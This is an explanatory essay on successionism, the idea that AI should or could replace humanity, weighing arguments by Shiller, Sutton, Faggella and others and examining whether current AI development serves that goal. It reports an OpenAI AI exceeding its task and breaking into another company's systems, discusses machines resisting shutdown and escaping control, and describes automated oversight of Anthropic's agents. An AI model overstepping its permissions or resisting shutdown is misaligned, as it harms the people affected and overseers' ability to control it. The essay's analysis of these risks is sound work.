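# Could AI development be directed toward replacing humanity, and what could stop it?

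## What replacing humanity could mean, and where the idea came from

In the broadest sense, artificial intelligence (AI) would replace humanity if machines took over from humans as workers, decision-makers or a species. The English writer Samuel Butler described this idea in a letter to a newspaper in 1863, before computers existed. For most of the time since, it was mainly a subject for satire, robotics laboratories and informal debate. Today some people in and around the AI industry believe that machines should succeed humanity. Critics of the industry argue that it is building humanity's replacement whether or not anyone there wants to.

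### Workers, decision-makers, species

People who argue about replacement often mean different things by it. Machines replace workers when they do the jobs that employers used to pay people to do. They replace decision-makers when they decide what firms, armies and governments do. They replace the human species when they survive and humans die out or nearly die out.

Machines can replace workers without replacing humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec describes such a period in his book *Robot*. According to the publisher's synopsis, carried by the bookseller Blackwell's, an army of robots first causes mass unemployment, and humans then live very comfortably off a fully automated economy. Moravec expects machines to supplant humanity only after this period, during which people have no jobs but are alive and still in charge.

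Machines can also rule while humans still do much of the work. The British cyberneticist Kevin Warwick imagined such a future for the year 2050 in a 1998 book. In a passage that Fehlinger (1999) copied to a mailing list in *Professor cyborg*, machines give the orders and keep many humans as general labourers, because humans can still follow commands in a very limited vocabulary.

Replacing the species would also bring about the other two kinds of replacement, because no humans would be left to work or make decisions. But the other two don't have to happen first. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander tells a deliberately bleak story about a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It kills all humans and turns the galaxy into paperclips. The story doesn't require people to have lost their jobs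 or given up their governments beforehand.

So evidence about one kind of replacement may be weak evidence about another. When a firm replaces its clerks with software, that is directly relevant to the future of clerical work but only very loosely relevant to whether humanity survives.

### Goal or side effect

Intent matters as much as the kind of replacement. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) imagines an engineer in charge of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but floods a region that contains an anthill. The ants drown, which the engineer foresaw as a side effect of the project. Their deaths would be the goal if the engineer hated ants and flooded the region to kill them, and would be unforeseen if the engineer had never surveyed the region.

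The same distinctions apply to AI. One developer might build machines intended to succeed humanity. Another might want only profit or cures for diseases, but build the machines even though it expects people to lose their jobs or their say in decisions. A third might wrongly expect no such losses. A company can truthfully deny that it wants to replace anyone, but that doesn't answer a critic who accuses it of being reckless or failing to foresee the consequences. Evidence about what AI leaders believe mostly helps show whether replacement is their goal, while evidence about markets and technology mostly helps show whether it could happen as a side effect.

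Machines may also have goals, so the question of intent applies to them as well as to their builders. Alexander's paperclip maximizer kills people as a consequence of pursuing its goal, though their deaths are not the goal itself, and its builders presumably foresaw none of this.

*Successor machines* are AI systems that carry on civilisation in place of humans, and *successionism* is the view that humanity should accept or welcome being succeeded by them. *Transhumanism* is the programme of using technology to change and enhance humans, so that they might live longer or think faster. A person can hold either view without the other, though the two overlap in anyone who hopes to become a machine. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking.

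*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Tegmark's three stages of life show why people consider this so important. Bacteria, his "Life 1.0", evolve both their bodies and their behaviour. Humans, "Life 2.0", evolve their bodies but learn much of what they know, so they can change their "software" within a lifetime. "Life 3.0" would design its hardware as well. Whether a world of such beings would count as "post-human" depends on how the term is defined, which is disputed.

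### Butler, Moravec and Warwick

Butler spent four years in New Zealand and obtained Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived, according to the chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin*. On 13 June 1863, *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life beside plants and animals. He calls the lever their earliest ancestor and traces the watch back to the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He argues that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. He concludes that people are creating their own successors, because every day they give machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves.

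Butler predicts that machines will rule and that humans will live on under them. He expects man to be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and probably to live better than in his present "wild state". He is optimistic because machines need people to feed them, repair them and build the next generation, so they would be as badly off without humans as humans would be without their animals. This reassurance holds only while machines cannot reproduce on their own. Butler notes that machinery already helps to make machinery, and he allows that machines might one day develop reproductive organs, but he thinks that day is very remote.

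It is hard to tell how much of this Butler means. He praises the machines he predicts will rule us for their freedom from avarice and jealousy, then ends by demanding that people destroy every machine immediately. If that is impossible, he adds, human servitude has already begun. The praise is ironic, and the closing alarm may be too. He developed the ideas further in *Erewhon*, as *The Press* recalled in 1935.

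Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, gave the idea a timetable. His book *Mind Children* came out in 1988, and Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, adapted it as an article. His estimate starts from the retina of the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each delivering some ten results a second, and a computer-vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such result:

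1,000,000 fibres × 10 results × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second.

The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. As a compromise, Moravec multiplies his estimate of the retina's computing power by 10,000. This gives 10 trillion instructions a second for a brain, about a million times the power of a typical desk computer of the time. By his figures, the cost of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a millionfold gain would take forty years, so a personal computer should match a brain shortly before 2030.

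The compromise factor is close to a guess, but at his rate of progress, a tenfold error in either direction moves the date by less than seven years. Software is the larger doubt. Moravec concedes that the AI programs of his day had no common sense, and that a medical program given the symptoms of a faulty car would probably prescribe an antibiotic. He expected robotics to supply the common sense. Robots would first learn from success and trouble, then (perhaps by 2020) rehearse actions in a simulated world, and around 2030 combine with reasoning software from the rest of the field. He had also moved the date before. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, recalls that earlier versions of his essay predicted human competence in twenty years, on machines costing millions of dollars.

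Moravec's forecast removes Butler's guarantee, because machines that maintain, reproduce and improve themselves do not need people. In *Mind Children* Moravec writes of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and says that what awaits is "not oblivion". He welcomed the replacement of workers first, and eventually of the species, as the next step in a cultural evolution that no longer requires human genes. But his welcome depended on being able to join the machines. In *After Life* he finds it disappointing to be upstaged and to spend a long life listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby-talk, so he turned to ways of moving a human mind out of its body.

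Warwick made a similar forecast and feared it. *March of the Machines* appeared on 6 March 1997, and the next day Warwick (1997) summarized its argument in *Come in humans, your time is up*. He argued that humans dominate the earth because they are the most intelligent things on it, and that nothing prevents machines from becoming more intelligent than humans. He also argued that people could not always switch the machines off. If two countries each left their defence to an automatic system, whichever switched its system off would be open to attack, so neither would do it. He thought the internet was already too big and too necessary for anyone to turn off. He expected the outcome for humans to be "a life of slavery", with human farms and perhaps human pets.

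According to the publisher's description of the book, Warwick called for an anti-proliferation treaty. Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher, later predicted a war over whether to build such machines.

In Times Higher Education, the committee of the SSAISB, which called itself Britain's largest and oldest AI society, compared Warwick to an astrologer. It worried in particular about the children who would watch him give the Royal Institution Christmas Lectures. The critics had a point about his dates. According to the same publisher's description, robots might be as intelligent as humans within ten years, but this had not happened by 2007. Warwick's argument about the off-switch still holds without a date, because it depends on rivalry and reliance, which can both grow while machines are still fairly stupid.

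### The quarrel between Larry Page and Elon Musk

In July 2015, Larry Page and Elon Musk had the same disagreement at Musk's party in Napa Valley. Page was a co-founder of Google and its chief executive, Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and both had the money to act on their views. Tegmark, a guest, watched them argue into the early morning. By his account, Page defended digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and was almost certain that things would go well if people let digital minds be free. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything humans care about. At times Page called him "specieist", accusing him of treating some life forms as inferior because they were made of silicon.

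For *Ego, fear and money*, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) of The New York Times interviewed more than 80 people, two of whom had been at the party. In their version, Page expected humans to merge with intelligent machines, and many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until the best won. The merger is a transhumanist hope, but the competition could end with humanity being replaced, a possibility Page seems to have accepted without making it his aim. None of these accounts comes from Page himself. The essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* suggests that others in the industry hold similar views.

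The date of the falling-out is also uncertain. Fortune (2023), drawing on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, places it at a birthday party in 2013, but the two men may have had the same argument more than once.

On 28 April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the ChatGPT maker he co-founded in 2015 and left in 2018. He told the jury that OpenAI exists "because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He said Page had objected to his placing humanity's survival above that of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

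This account is probably too simple. Metz and colleagues give a second motive, Musk's anger at losing DeepMind, a London AI laboratory in which he had invested and which Google bought. When Musk sued OpenAI, its lawyers told the jury that he resented losing a power struggle and now ran a competitor. The court never had to decide which account was right, because the jury found that he had sued too late, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). The judge dismissed his claims.

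### Why people now argue about it in earnest

A few years before that party, AI had made the news by recognising cats, with 16% accuracy. In August 2022, according to Metz and colleagues, OpenAI showed its model GPT-4 to Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who had doubted that language models could pass an advanced biology test. It got 59 of 60 questions right. By late 2026, newer commercial systems write and test software, answer hard questions in most academic subjects, and carry out long sequences of steps on a computer with little supervision. People are paid to do such work, so replacing workers is now a practical question for employers and can be imagined without Moravec's robots. None of this means that AI will replace decision-makers or the species, but the companies building the systems have the means to continue. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in May 2026. The judge in Musk's case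 made clear that she did not want a debate over AI's dangers, the Los Angeles Times noted in *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Protesters debated those dangers outside the courthouse and decried both Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

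## Arguments that machines should take humanity's place, and the replies

Accounts of Larry Page's quarrel with Elon Musk describe Page's confidence in digital life but little of his reasoning. Other successionists have argued their case in more detail, but they don't all want the same thing. The philosopher Derek Shiller thinks machines should replace the human species. The computer scientist Richard Sutton and the entrepreneur Dan Faggella care more about machines replacing humans as decision-makers. Some of their arguments are about what would be good and others are about what they consider inevitable, so an objection to one may not apply to another.

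### Better lives

The most careful of these arguments appeared in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, relies on four premises:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and prejudice.
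3. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make future lives much better, we should make it, even if different beings would then come to exist.
4. Land, energy and raw materials are finite, and they would support better lives if they went to artificial creatures instead of humans.

He concludes that once such creatures are possible, humanity should engineer its own extinction and leave its resources to them. He rules out force and suicide. Instead, each generation would have fewer children than the last, or have artificial children, who would keep the last humans company. He finds it about as plausible that we should also replace all other animals, because wild animals lead desperate lives.

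The third premise is the main moral claim in the argument, and Shiller defends it with the example of climate change. Decisions about pollution also affect who meets whom and which children they have. Many people who suffer in a hotter world would never have existed in a cooler one, so the pollution has not made them worse off. Most of us still think it is wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain. It seems to follow that we have reason to care how well future lives go, whoever lives them. If it is wrong to choose worse lives for a small gain, Shiller finds it hard to see why it would not be right to accept a small loss for better ones.

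An obvious alternative to replacing humans is to improve them. Shiller replies that our bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair, and that they need food, whose production already takes up much of the earth's surface. Some people think struggle and failure make a life worthwhile, and he answers that designers could give artificial creatures struggles too, in better proportions than ours. Others value human beings for the variety they add to the world, and to them he concedes that a token number of humans could live on in small communities. This concedes more than he admits, because a species with surviving communities isn't extinct, so he is now defending a world with far fewer humans rather than one with none.

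The rights of living people weaken the conclusion further. Shiller grants that people may have a right to natural children if they want them. Some will want them, and so will some of their children, so extinction would require either unanimous agreement across several generations or the coercion he has ruled out. The harm may not be small either. Shiller judges it mainly by whether the last humans could live in comfort, but people who hoped for human grandchildren would lose something they care about. He regards that hope as a bias in favour of our own species, though giving it up would hurt even if he is right.

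Shiller expects sceptics to attack the first premise, and he calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know whether a machine is conscious. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, describes two possibilities. Consciousness may be a basic feature of information processing, in which case anything clever enough to outcompete us would be at least as conscious as we are. Or it may belong only to a narrow range of systems. In humans it seems closely linked to brain waves, and existing AIs have nothing like them. If the second possibility is true, the machines in Shiller's utopia would feel nothing.

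Shiller replies that this doubt doesn't settle the moral question, since better science of the mind might remove the doubt. That is a fair philosophical point, but the doubt is still a good reason to wait. If there is an even chance that the machines feel nothing, their lives when they do feel would have to be twice as good as ours for the expected value to be the same. And if humanity had been replaced by machines that feel nothing, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

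Animal ethics has an older argument with the same structure. If only total welfare matters, a farmer does nothing wrong by killing an animal and breeding an equally happy one in its place. *Animal Business* cites the philosopher Chappell's reply that a doctor with two poisoned patients and enough anti-venom for one should find the choice horrible, even though either option saves one life. The patients are not mere containers for welfare, and saving one does not cancel the loss of the other. This is a strong reply to anyone who would kill people to make room for happier machines, but it has much less force against Shiller's proposal, because nobody in it dies early.

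### A worthy successor

Faggella, founder of the research firm Emerj (TechTarget, *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*), cares less about how happy future beings are than about how far their abilities can grow. In his view, human love and happiness are a tiny part of what minds could experience or do. What is worth carrying forward is "potentia", roughly all the powers by which life keeps itself going and grows. He argues that if an AI could carry potentia much further than humans can, humans should eventually let it steer the future. He calls such an AI a "worthy successor", which a summary of Samuel's *Inside the symposium where AI researchers debate creating humanity's 'worthy successor'* describes as so advanced that humanity would willingly cede control to it.

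Faggella's argument applies only to a "worthy" AI, so someone who agreed with him completely could still fight to stop an unworthy one.

Alexander's main reply is that we should expect unworthy successors by default. Even an AI with a single dull goal would study physics, because physics is useful for almost any goal. But art and music may come from human habits of showing off, or from accidents in the design of the human brain, and training an AI ruthlessly towards one goal might remove anything of the kind. It is also unclear whether millions of copies of one model would be more like a nation of individuals or a hive mind. Alexander doesn't insist that the future must be human. He thinks that making a successor we could be proud of takes the same work as making one we could trust to decide humanity's fate, and that people should do this work before they hand anything over.

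Using "potentia" as the test of worthiness raises another difficulty, because people would have to apply the test to minds that are better than theirs at arguing and at passing tests. If they can't say fairly precisely what potentia is, they can't tell a worthy successor from one that is merely persuasive.

Some people hope, as Moravec did, to avoid the choice by merging with the machines. Alexander doubts that the benefit of merging would last. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the grandmaster adds nothing. Alexander expects any advantage of human-machine hybrids to be similarly brief, and probably over before anyone can build them.

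### Inevitability and parenthood

Sutton, a Turing Award winner, helped to develop reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from the results of their own actions. He was Faggella's guest for an episode titled *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. His argument starts with a forecast, which the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports in four steps: the world has no consensus about how to proceed, researchers will eventually create true intelligence, it will surpass present human intelligence, and power naturally flows to the most intelligent agents. He concludes that machines will replace humans as the leading decision-makers. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) recommends that people embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

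The forecast doesn't support the recommendation, because it could be correct and still leave open whether to welcome that future. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that facts alone can't establish what ought to be. Kevin Warwick, for example, made much the same forecast in the 1990s, but he wanted a treaty to stop it from coming true.

The forecast has weak points too. The lack of consensus in 2025 could change. *Eigenism*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026), gives an example that suggests the fourth step is also less secure than it sounds. A baby is far less intelligent than its parents, yet they give up sleep, money and freedom for its sake, and not out of fear. Hendrycks uses the example to show how a weaker party can stay safe. It also shows that greater intelligence need not settle whose interests come first, though it doesn't show that AIs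 would feel about us as parents feel about babies.

Sutton suggests that people could regard AIs as their offspring, and so welcome them and take pride in what they achieve. Parents expect their children to outlive them and often hope that they will do better. So if AIs are our children in the relevant sense, being surpassed by them is a success.

The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that making such beings could give our own lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. This reason depends on the offspring being fairly human-like, however, and they can provide this meaning without replacing anybody. Parents can be proud of a child without agreeing to be replaced by that child, and AI researchers cannot agree to replacement on everyone else's behalf. Most people alive had no part in making these machines,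 and many have children of their own whom they would prefer to see inherit the world.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* summarizes another of Sutton's arguments. He thinks that holding powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical, and he warns that AIs kept in an inferior position may eventually assert themselves as our successors. The claim about slavery is hard to dismiss if AIs can suffer or have plans of their own. But humans could avoid enslaving such AIs by not creating them, or by giving them freedom and rights alongside humans, and neither option requires humans to give up control of the future.

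### Going along with the universe

Accelerationism is the view that people should speed up technological and market growth. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the movement called effective accelerationism (or "e/acc"), bases this view on thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. He argues that living things and economies sustain themselves by capturing and using up energy. Systems that do this well tend to spread over time, and intelligence makes them better at it. In his view, building more powerful intelligence therefore goes along with a tendency of the universe, and it doesn't matter whether that intelligence is human.

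A website promoting e/acc declares "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure", a line that Alexander repeats from Business Insider. As described here, e/acc gives no reason to object if humans disappear, though that is weaker than wanting them gone.

Verdon's argument has the same gap as Sutton's, but wider. A forest fire captures and uses up energy very quickly, and nobody thinks we owe it our support. Replacing energy with a quantity that sounds better to maximize, such as information, doesn't help much. Hendrycks notes that random television static takes more bits to encode than a sharp photograph does. To exclude the static, a successionist has to say which kinds of information are worth having, and the argument then no longer rests on physics.

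The British philosopher Nick Land, an earlier accelerationist, also describes technology and capital as a process that feeds on itself and leaves humans behind, but he promises no moral improvement at the end of it. A reader could accept everything Verdon claims about energy and still expect the future Land describes, so those claims don't justify Verdon's optimism on their own.

### If humans are dying out anyway

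Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, start from the opposite attitude to Shiller's. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that we should prevent our extinction. If Earth is the only place in the universe with anything of value, the end of life here might be the end of all value. But if climate change or a series of incurable viruses brings humanity close to extinction despite our efforts, they argue, we should pass on what we can to artificial heirs, perhaps humanoid robots that learn our characteristics by imitating us.

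This argument is the easiest to accept, because the machines would take nothing from anyone who could otherwise have lived. It is also the narrowest. It applies only to a slow catastrophe, since a sudden nuclear war would leave no time to build the machines unless people had prepared them in advance. It also assumes a world that can build robots capable of carrying on a civilisation but can't use similar technology to stop the viruses or survive the heat, an objection Lavazza and Vilaça raise themselves. Such a world is possible, but anyone in it should presumably try to save the humans first.

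They also set a lower standard for a successor than Alexander would. They say it should be at least sentient or rational, and they allow that even successors without conscious experience could preserve human knowledge as a gift to any visitors from space. But a very good library could do much of that, and few people would call it humanity's successor.

Their argument is weaker for a superintelligence that escapes control and kills everyone. They suggest it might count as a "super-successor" because humans made and educated it, and they compare it to Cain, who killed Abel and still had descendants both good and bad. By that standard, almost any machine that outlived us would qualify. They argued for heirs because something valuable would otherwise disappear, but a machine that killed us and had nothing of value in it would not preserve anything valuable.

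### Partiality

Shiller, Faggella and Verdon all judge the future impartially. If that is the right way to judge it, humans should keep their place only if they are better than the alternatives. Nina Panickssery, who has argued against successionism on X and Substack, rejects that starting point and defends partiality toward one's own kind. Parents may feed their own daughter first without proving that she is better than the neighbours' daughter. In the same way, humans may want a human future without showing that it would be the best one by an impartial standard.

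Shiller answers that people have said similar things about their own race and sex. This is a serious answer, since partiality has excused a great deal of cruelty, but refusing to be destroyed by another group is different from being prejudiced against it. Alexander responds by imagining an alien fleet coming to kill us and take the earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and have hopes and dreams of their own, but he bets that even Page would fight them. He adds that it would be very strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

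Alexander's concern in that story is the rights to life, liberty and property, and he would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that didn't want to replace us by force. His reply is therefore an objection to conquest but not to Shiller's slow decline in births. Partiality applies to both, because someone who wants human descendants has a reason to oppose even a peaceful end to humanity. Its weakness is that anyone can use it, including an AI that cared about its own kind and wanted to defend its own takeover.

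Hendrycks tries to turn partiality into a formula that both humans and AIs could use. A utilitarian adds up everyone's wellbeing with equal weight, while an eigenist weights each being's wellbeing by its "connectedness", the share of one's own pattern of memories, values and relationships that the being carries. A community can do the same with its shared history and way of life. Hendrycks divides up the shares using a rule from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley that credits contributors only for what they add beyond the others, so beings that carry the same piece of the pattern split the credit for it.

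Suppose a town has ten people, each with a wellbeing of 10. Eighty percent of the town's pattern is distinctive and is split equally among them, with no overlap. The other 20%, such as a common language, is generic and shared by all ten. Each person then carries a tenth of the pattern, so the town scores 10 × 0.1 × 10 = 10.

Now 90 AIs arrive, each with a wellbeing of only 1. They speak the language but have no history with anyone in town. A hundred beings now split the credit for the generic 20%, so the AIs hold 18% of the pattern and the people hold 82%:

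(0.82 × 10) + (0.18 × 1) = 8.38.

The score has gone down, even though every new life is worth living. By a utilitarian's count, total wellbeing has risen from 100 to 190. Adding a million more AIs would not help, because all the newcomers together can never hold more than 20% of the pattern.

This deals with huge crowds of barely happy machines, the case Hendrycks works out mathematically. Shiller's machines are happier than we are, so adding them raises the score instead of lowering it. If the 90 newcomers had a wellbeing of 20, the town's score would rise to 11.8. If they then replaced the people entirely, the distinctive 80% would be lost and the score would drop to 0.2 × 20 = 4. So an eigenist could welcome happier machines and still oppose their replacing humanity. But machines with a wellbeing above 50 would outscore the original town even without the people, and the threshold would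 be lower for machines that had absorbed more of the town's history. Keeping the people as well would score higher still, unless resources ran short, which is Shiller's fourth premise.

The formula also assumes that connectedness should affect how much a life counts, which Shiller would question and arithmetic can't settle. Hendrycks relies here on examples, such as a mayor of Chicago who could sell the city's parks to pay for a supercomputer that feels pleasure thousands of times more intense than any human's. Most people would call the sale a betrayal of the residents. If they are right, at least some people in positions of trust should be partial toward the people they serve, and a government deciding on behalf of its citizens whether machines may succeed them would be in much the same position as the mayor.

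### How people judge extinction

These arguments depend heavily on intuitions about human extinction, and there is some evidence of how common those intuitions are. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. The same people were close to neutral on whether adding a happy person makes the world better, averaging 4.45 on a seven-point scale. It seems that few of them would find it obvious that we should fill the world with happy machines.

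The main experiments used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. People who chose the latter judged extinction "uniquely bad", far worse than a disaster from which humanity could recover. Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned participants in a British sample of 1,251 and a US sample of 855 to different versions of the question.

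| Version of the question | British sample: extinction uniquely bad | US sample: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| Kills people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Kills people, and survivors' descendants would reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

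The sterility version is closest to Shiller's proposal, because humanity ends without anyone being killed. Twice as many British participants judged the loss of the last 20% to be the greater loss in this version as in the first, where people died. This suggests that a fair number of people see the end of humanity as a serious loss in itself, so Shiller can't assume they would consider a peaceful extinction a minor loss. The evidence from the United States is weaker, because the increase there was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The sterility version also describes a sudden catastrophe that nobody chose, whereas Shiller has a voluntary decline in mind.

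The utopia version gives his view a little support. People cared much more about losing the future when told it would be very good, so the quality of future lives matters to them, as it does to him. Views also vary considerably between groups. Among 71 people whose main cause was reducing existential risk, 86% of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad even in the plain version.

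None of the versions mentioned machine successors. In the utopia version, participants read that extinction would also destroy all human knowledge and culture, which is part of what Lavazza and Vilaça want artificial heirs to save. Some participants may have minded losing the knowledge and culture more than losing the humans, but their answers don't show which loss mattered more to them.

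## If replacing humanity were the goal, would developers build the machines?

Most people would probably reject the case for replacing humanity, but someone determined to do it might not need their agreement if companies were going to build the necessary machines anyway. So it matters whether today's AI development would serve that goal, and whether enough people would do the work if the goal were public. The answers can differ, just as a tractor factory can switch to making tanks fairly easily but its workers might refuse.

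### What a replacement programme would need

To take over from humans as workers, decision-makers and a species, machines would have to be able to:

1. do all the work that humans do;
2. act without supervision;
3. design and build their own successors;
4. stop people from shutting them down.

AI companies say openly that they want to build machines that could replace a great many workers. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described AI as "a general labor substitute for humans", a phrase the journalist Garrison Lovely quotes in the newsletter Obsolete. Neither description covers everything people do, such as raising children, which parents mostly do without pay. Amodei also expects people to keep some activities for themselves even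 where AI does them better.

It is harder to judge how much supervision developers intend to keep. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while humans oversee it. It had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured. Claude did much of the remaining work as a collaborator, completing large pieces under close human direction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026).

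Anthropic already automates most of the oversight of its agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of its agents' decisions from that month. Software checked each action in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. Only about 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers, though researchers also provide some supervision when they give the agents tasks and use the results.

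### AI doing AI research

The companies have moved quickly towards machines that build their own successors. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). After reading the document that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that recursive self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

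Anthropic's figures suggest that AI already does much of the development work. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, and that its engineers were producing about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, because engineers using AI may produce a lot of code that nobody needs.

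METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's confidential research and unreleased models and interviewing its staff to measure how fast its AI was improving. Since October 2025, scores on a range of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR thought AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration (CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*). The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so it is fairly clear that progress sped up, but uncertain by how much. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. The result surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

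Staff who used the most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, much more than the measured speed-up. They may overestimate how much the model helps them, or it may help with only part of what progress requires. The newest model had also been available for only a small part of the period METR measured. In any case, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

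A few days later Anthropic told investors that it had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. A company can cross this threshold if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI to help double the pace of progress, so that two years' worth of progress takes one year. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic relied on an expected doubling, based on future models and its overall rate of progress. The company does not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model at the time, is close to replacing its researchers.

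Outsiders can't check this forecast properly. Anthropic withheld some of the figures METR had seen, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That worry is reasonable, but withholding the figures leaves the public relying on the company's judgement about one of the most important steps towards replacement.

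In November, Anthropic said that it did not expect to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight or understanding, and that it might change its policy to keep people in control (UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*). This forecast about safety is weaker than a promise, because Anthropic could later decide that the process had become safe, or count very little oversight as "meaningful". The statement also appeared in a document that had to disclose risks to investors, so the company deserves only limited credit for candour. Even so, its stated position is that people should stay involved, and a programme to replace humanity would eventually have to remove them.

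Developers' work differs most clearly from a programme to replace humanity in its approach to shutdown. According to NDTV Profit, a spokesperson said that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Someone who sincerely wanted AI to replace humanity would have much less use for such training. Richard Sutton, who compares AIs to children, asked a reporter whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing, according to an excerpt on Slashdot.

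The training doesn't always work. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI had gone beyond its assigned task and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. But such failures are poor evidence that developers want to lose control of their machines.

Someone who wanted to replace humanity would therefore not need to change most of today's AI development, because they would want the same research and data centres as a company that wanted only profit. The two would differ mainly near the end of development, when the successionist removed the remaining supervision and the off-switch.

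### Inferring the goal from the conduct

Even if companies are building what replacing humanity would require, that doesn't show that replacement is their goal. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability in light of evidence, conduct that fits a goal perfectly is still weak evidence for that goal if it fits other goals nearly as well.

Imagine 1,000 AI developers. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, and none is an estimate of anyone's real intentions. Fifty of the developers, or 5%, want machines to replace humans as decision-makers or as a species. The other 950 want profit, prestige or cures for diseases. All 50 of those who want replacement automate AI research as fast as they can. So do 760 of the other 950, because it pays. Among the developers who automate AI research, the share who want replacement is:

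50 ÷ (50 + 760) = 6.2%.

Learning that a developer automates AI research raises the probability only from 5% to 6.2%. Learning that the developer also buys many chips would barely raise the probability further, since any developer automating AI research needs them.

Now suppose that 684 of the 760 train their machines to accept shutdown, and that 15 of the 50 do so too, perhaps to avoid suspicion or because their successor isn't ready. The share who want replacement among developers who do both things is:

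15 ÷ (15 + 684) = 2.1%.

Training a machine to accept shutdown is therefore decent evidence against the goal, though it can't rule out someone patient. Removing the off-switch would be much stronger evidence in favour. If 30 of the 50 would deliberately make their machines impossible to switch off, but only 10 of the 760 would, the share becomes:

30 ÷ (30 + 10) = 75%.

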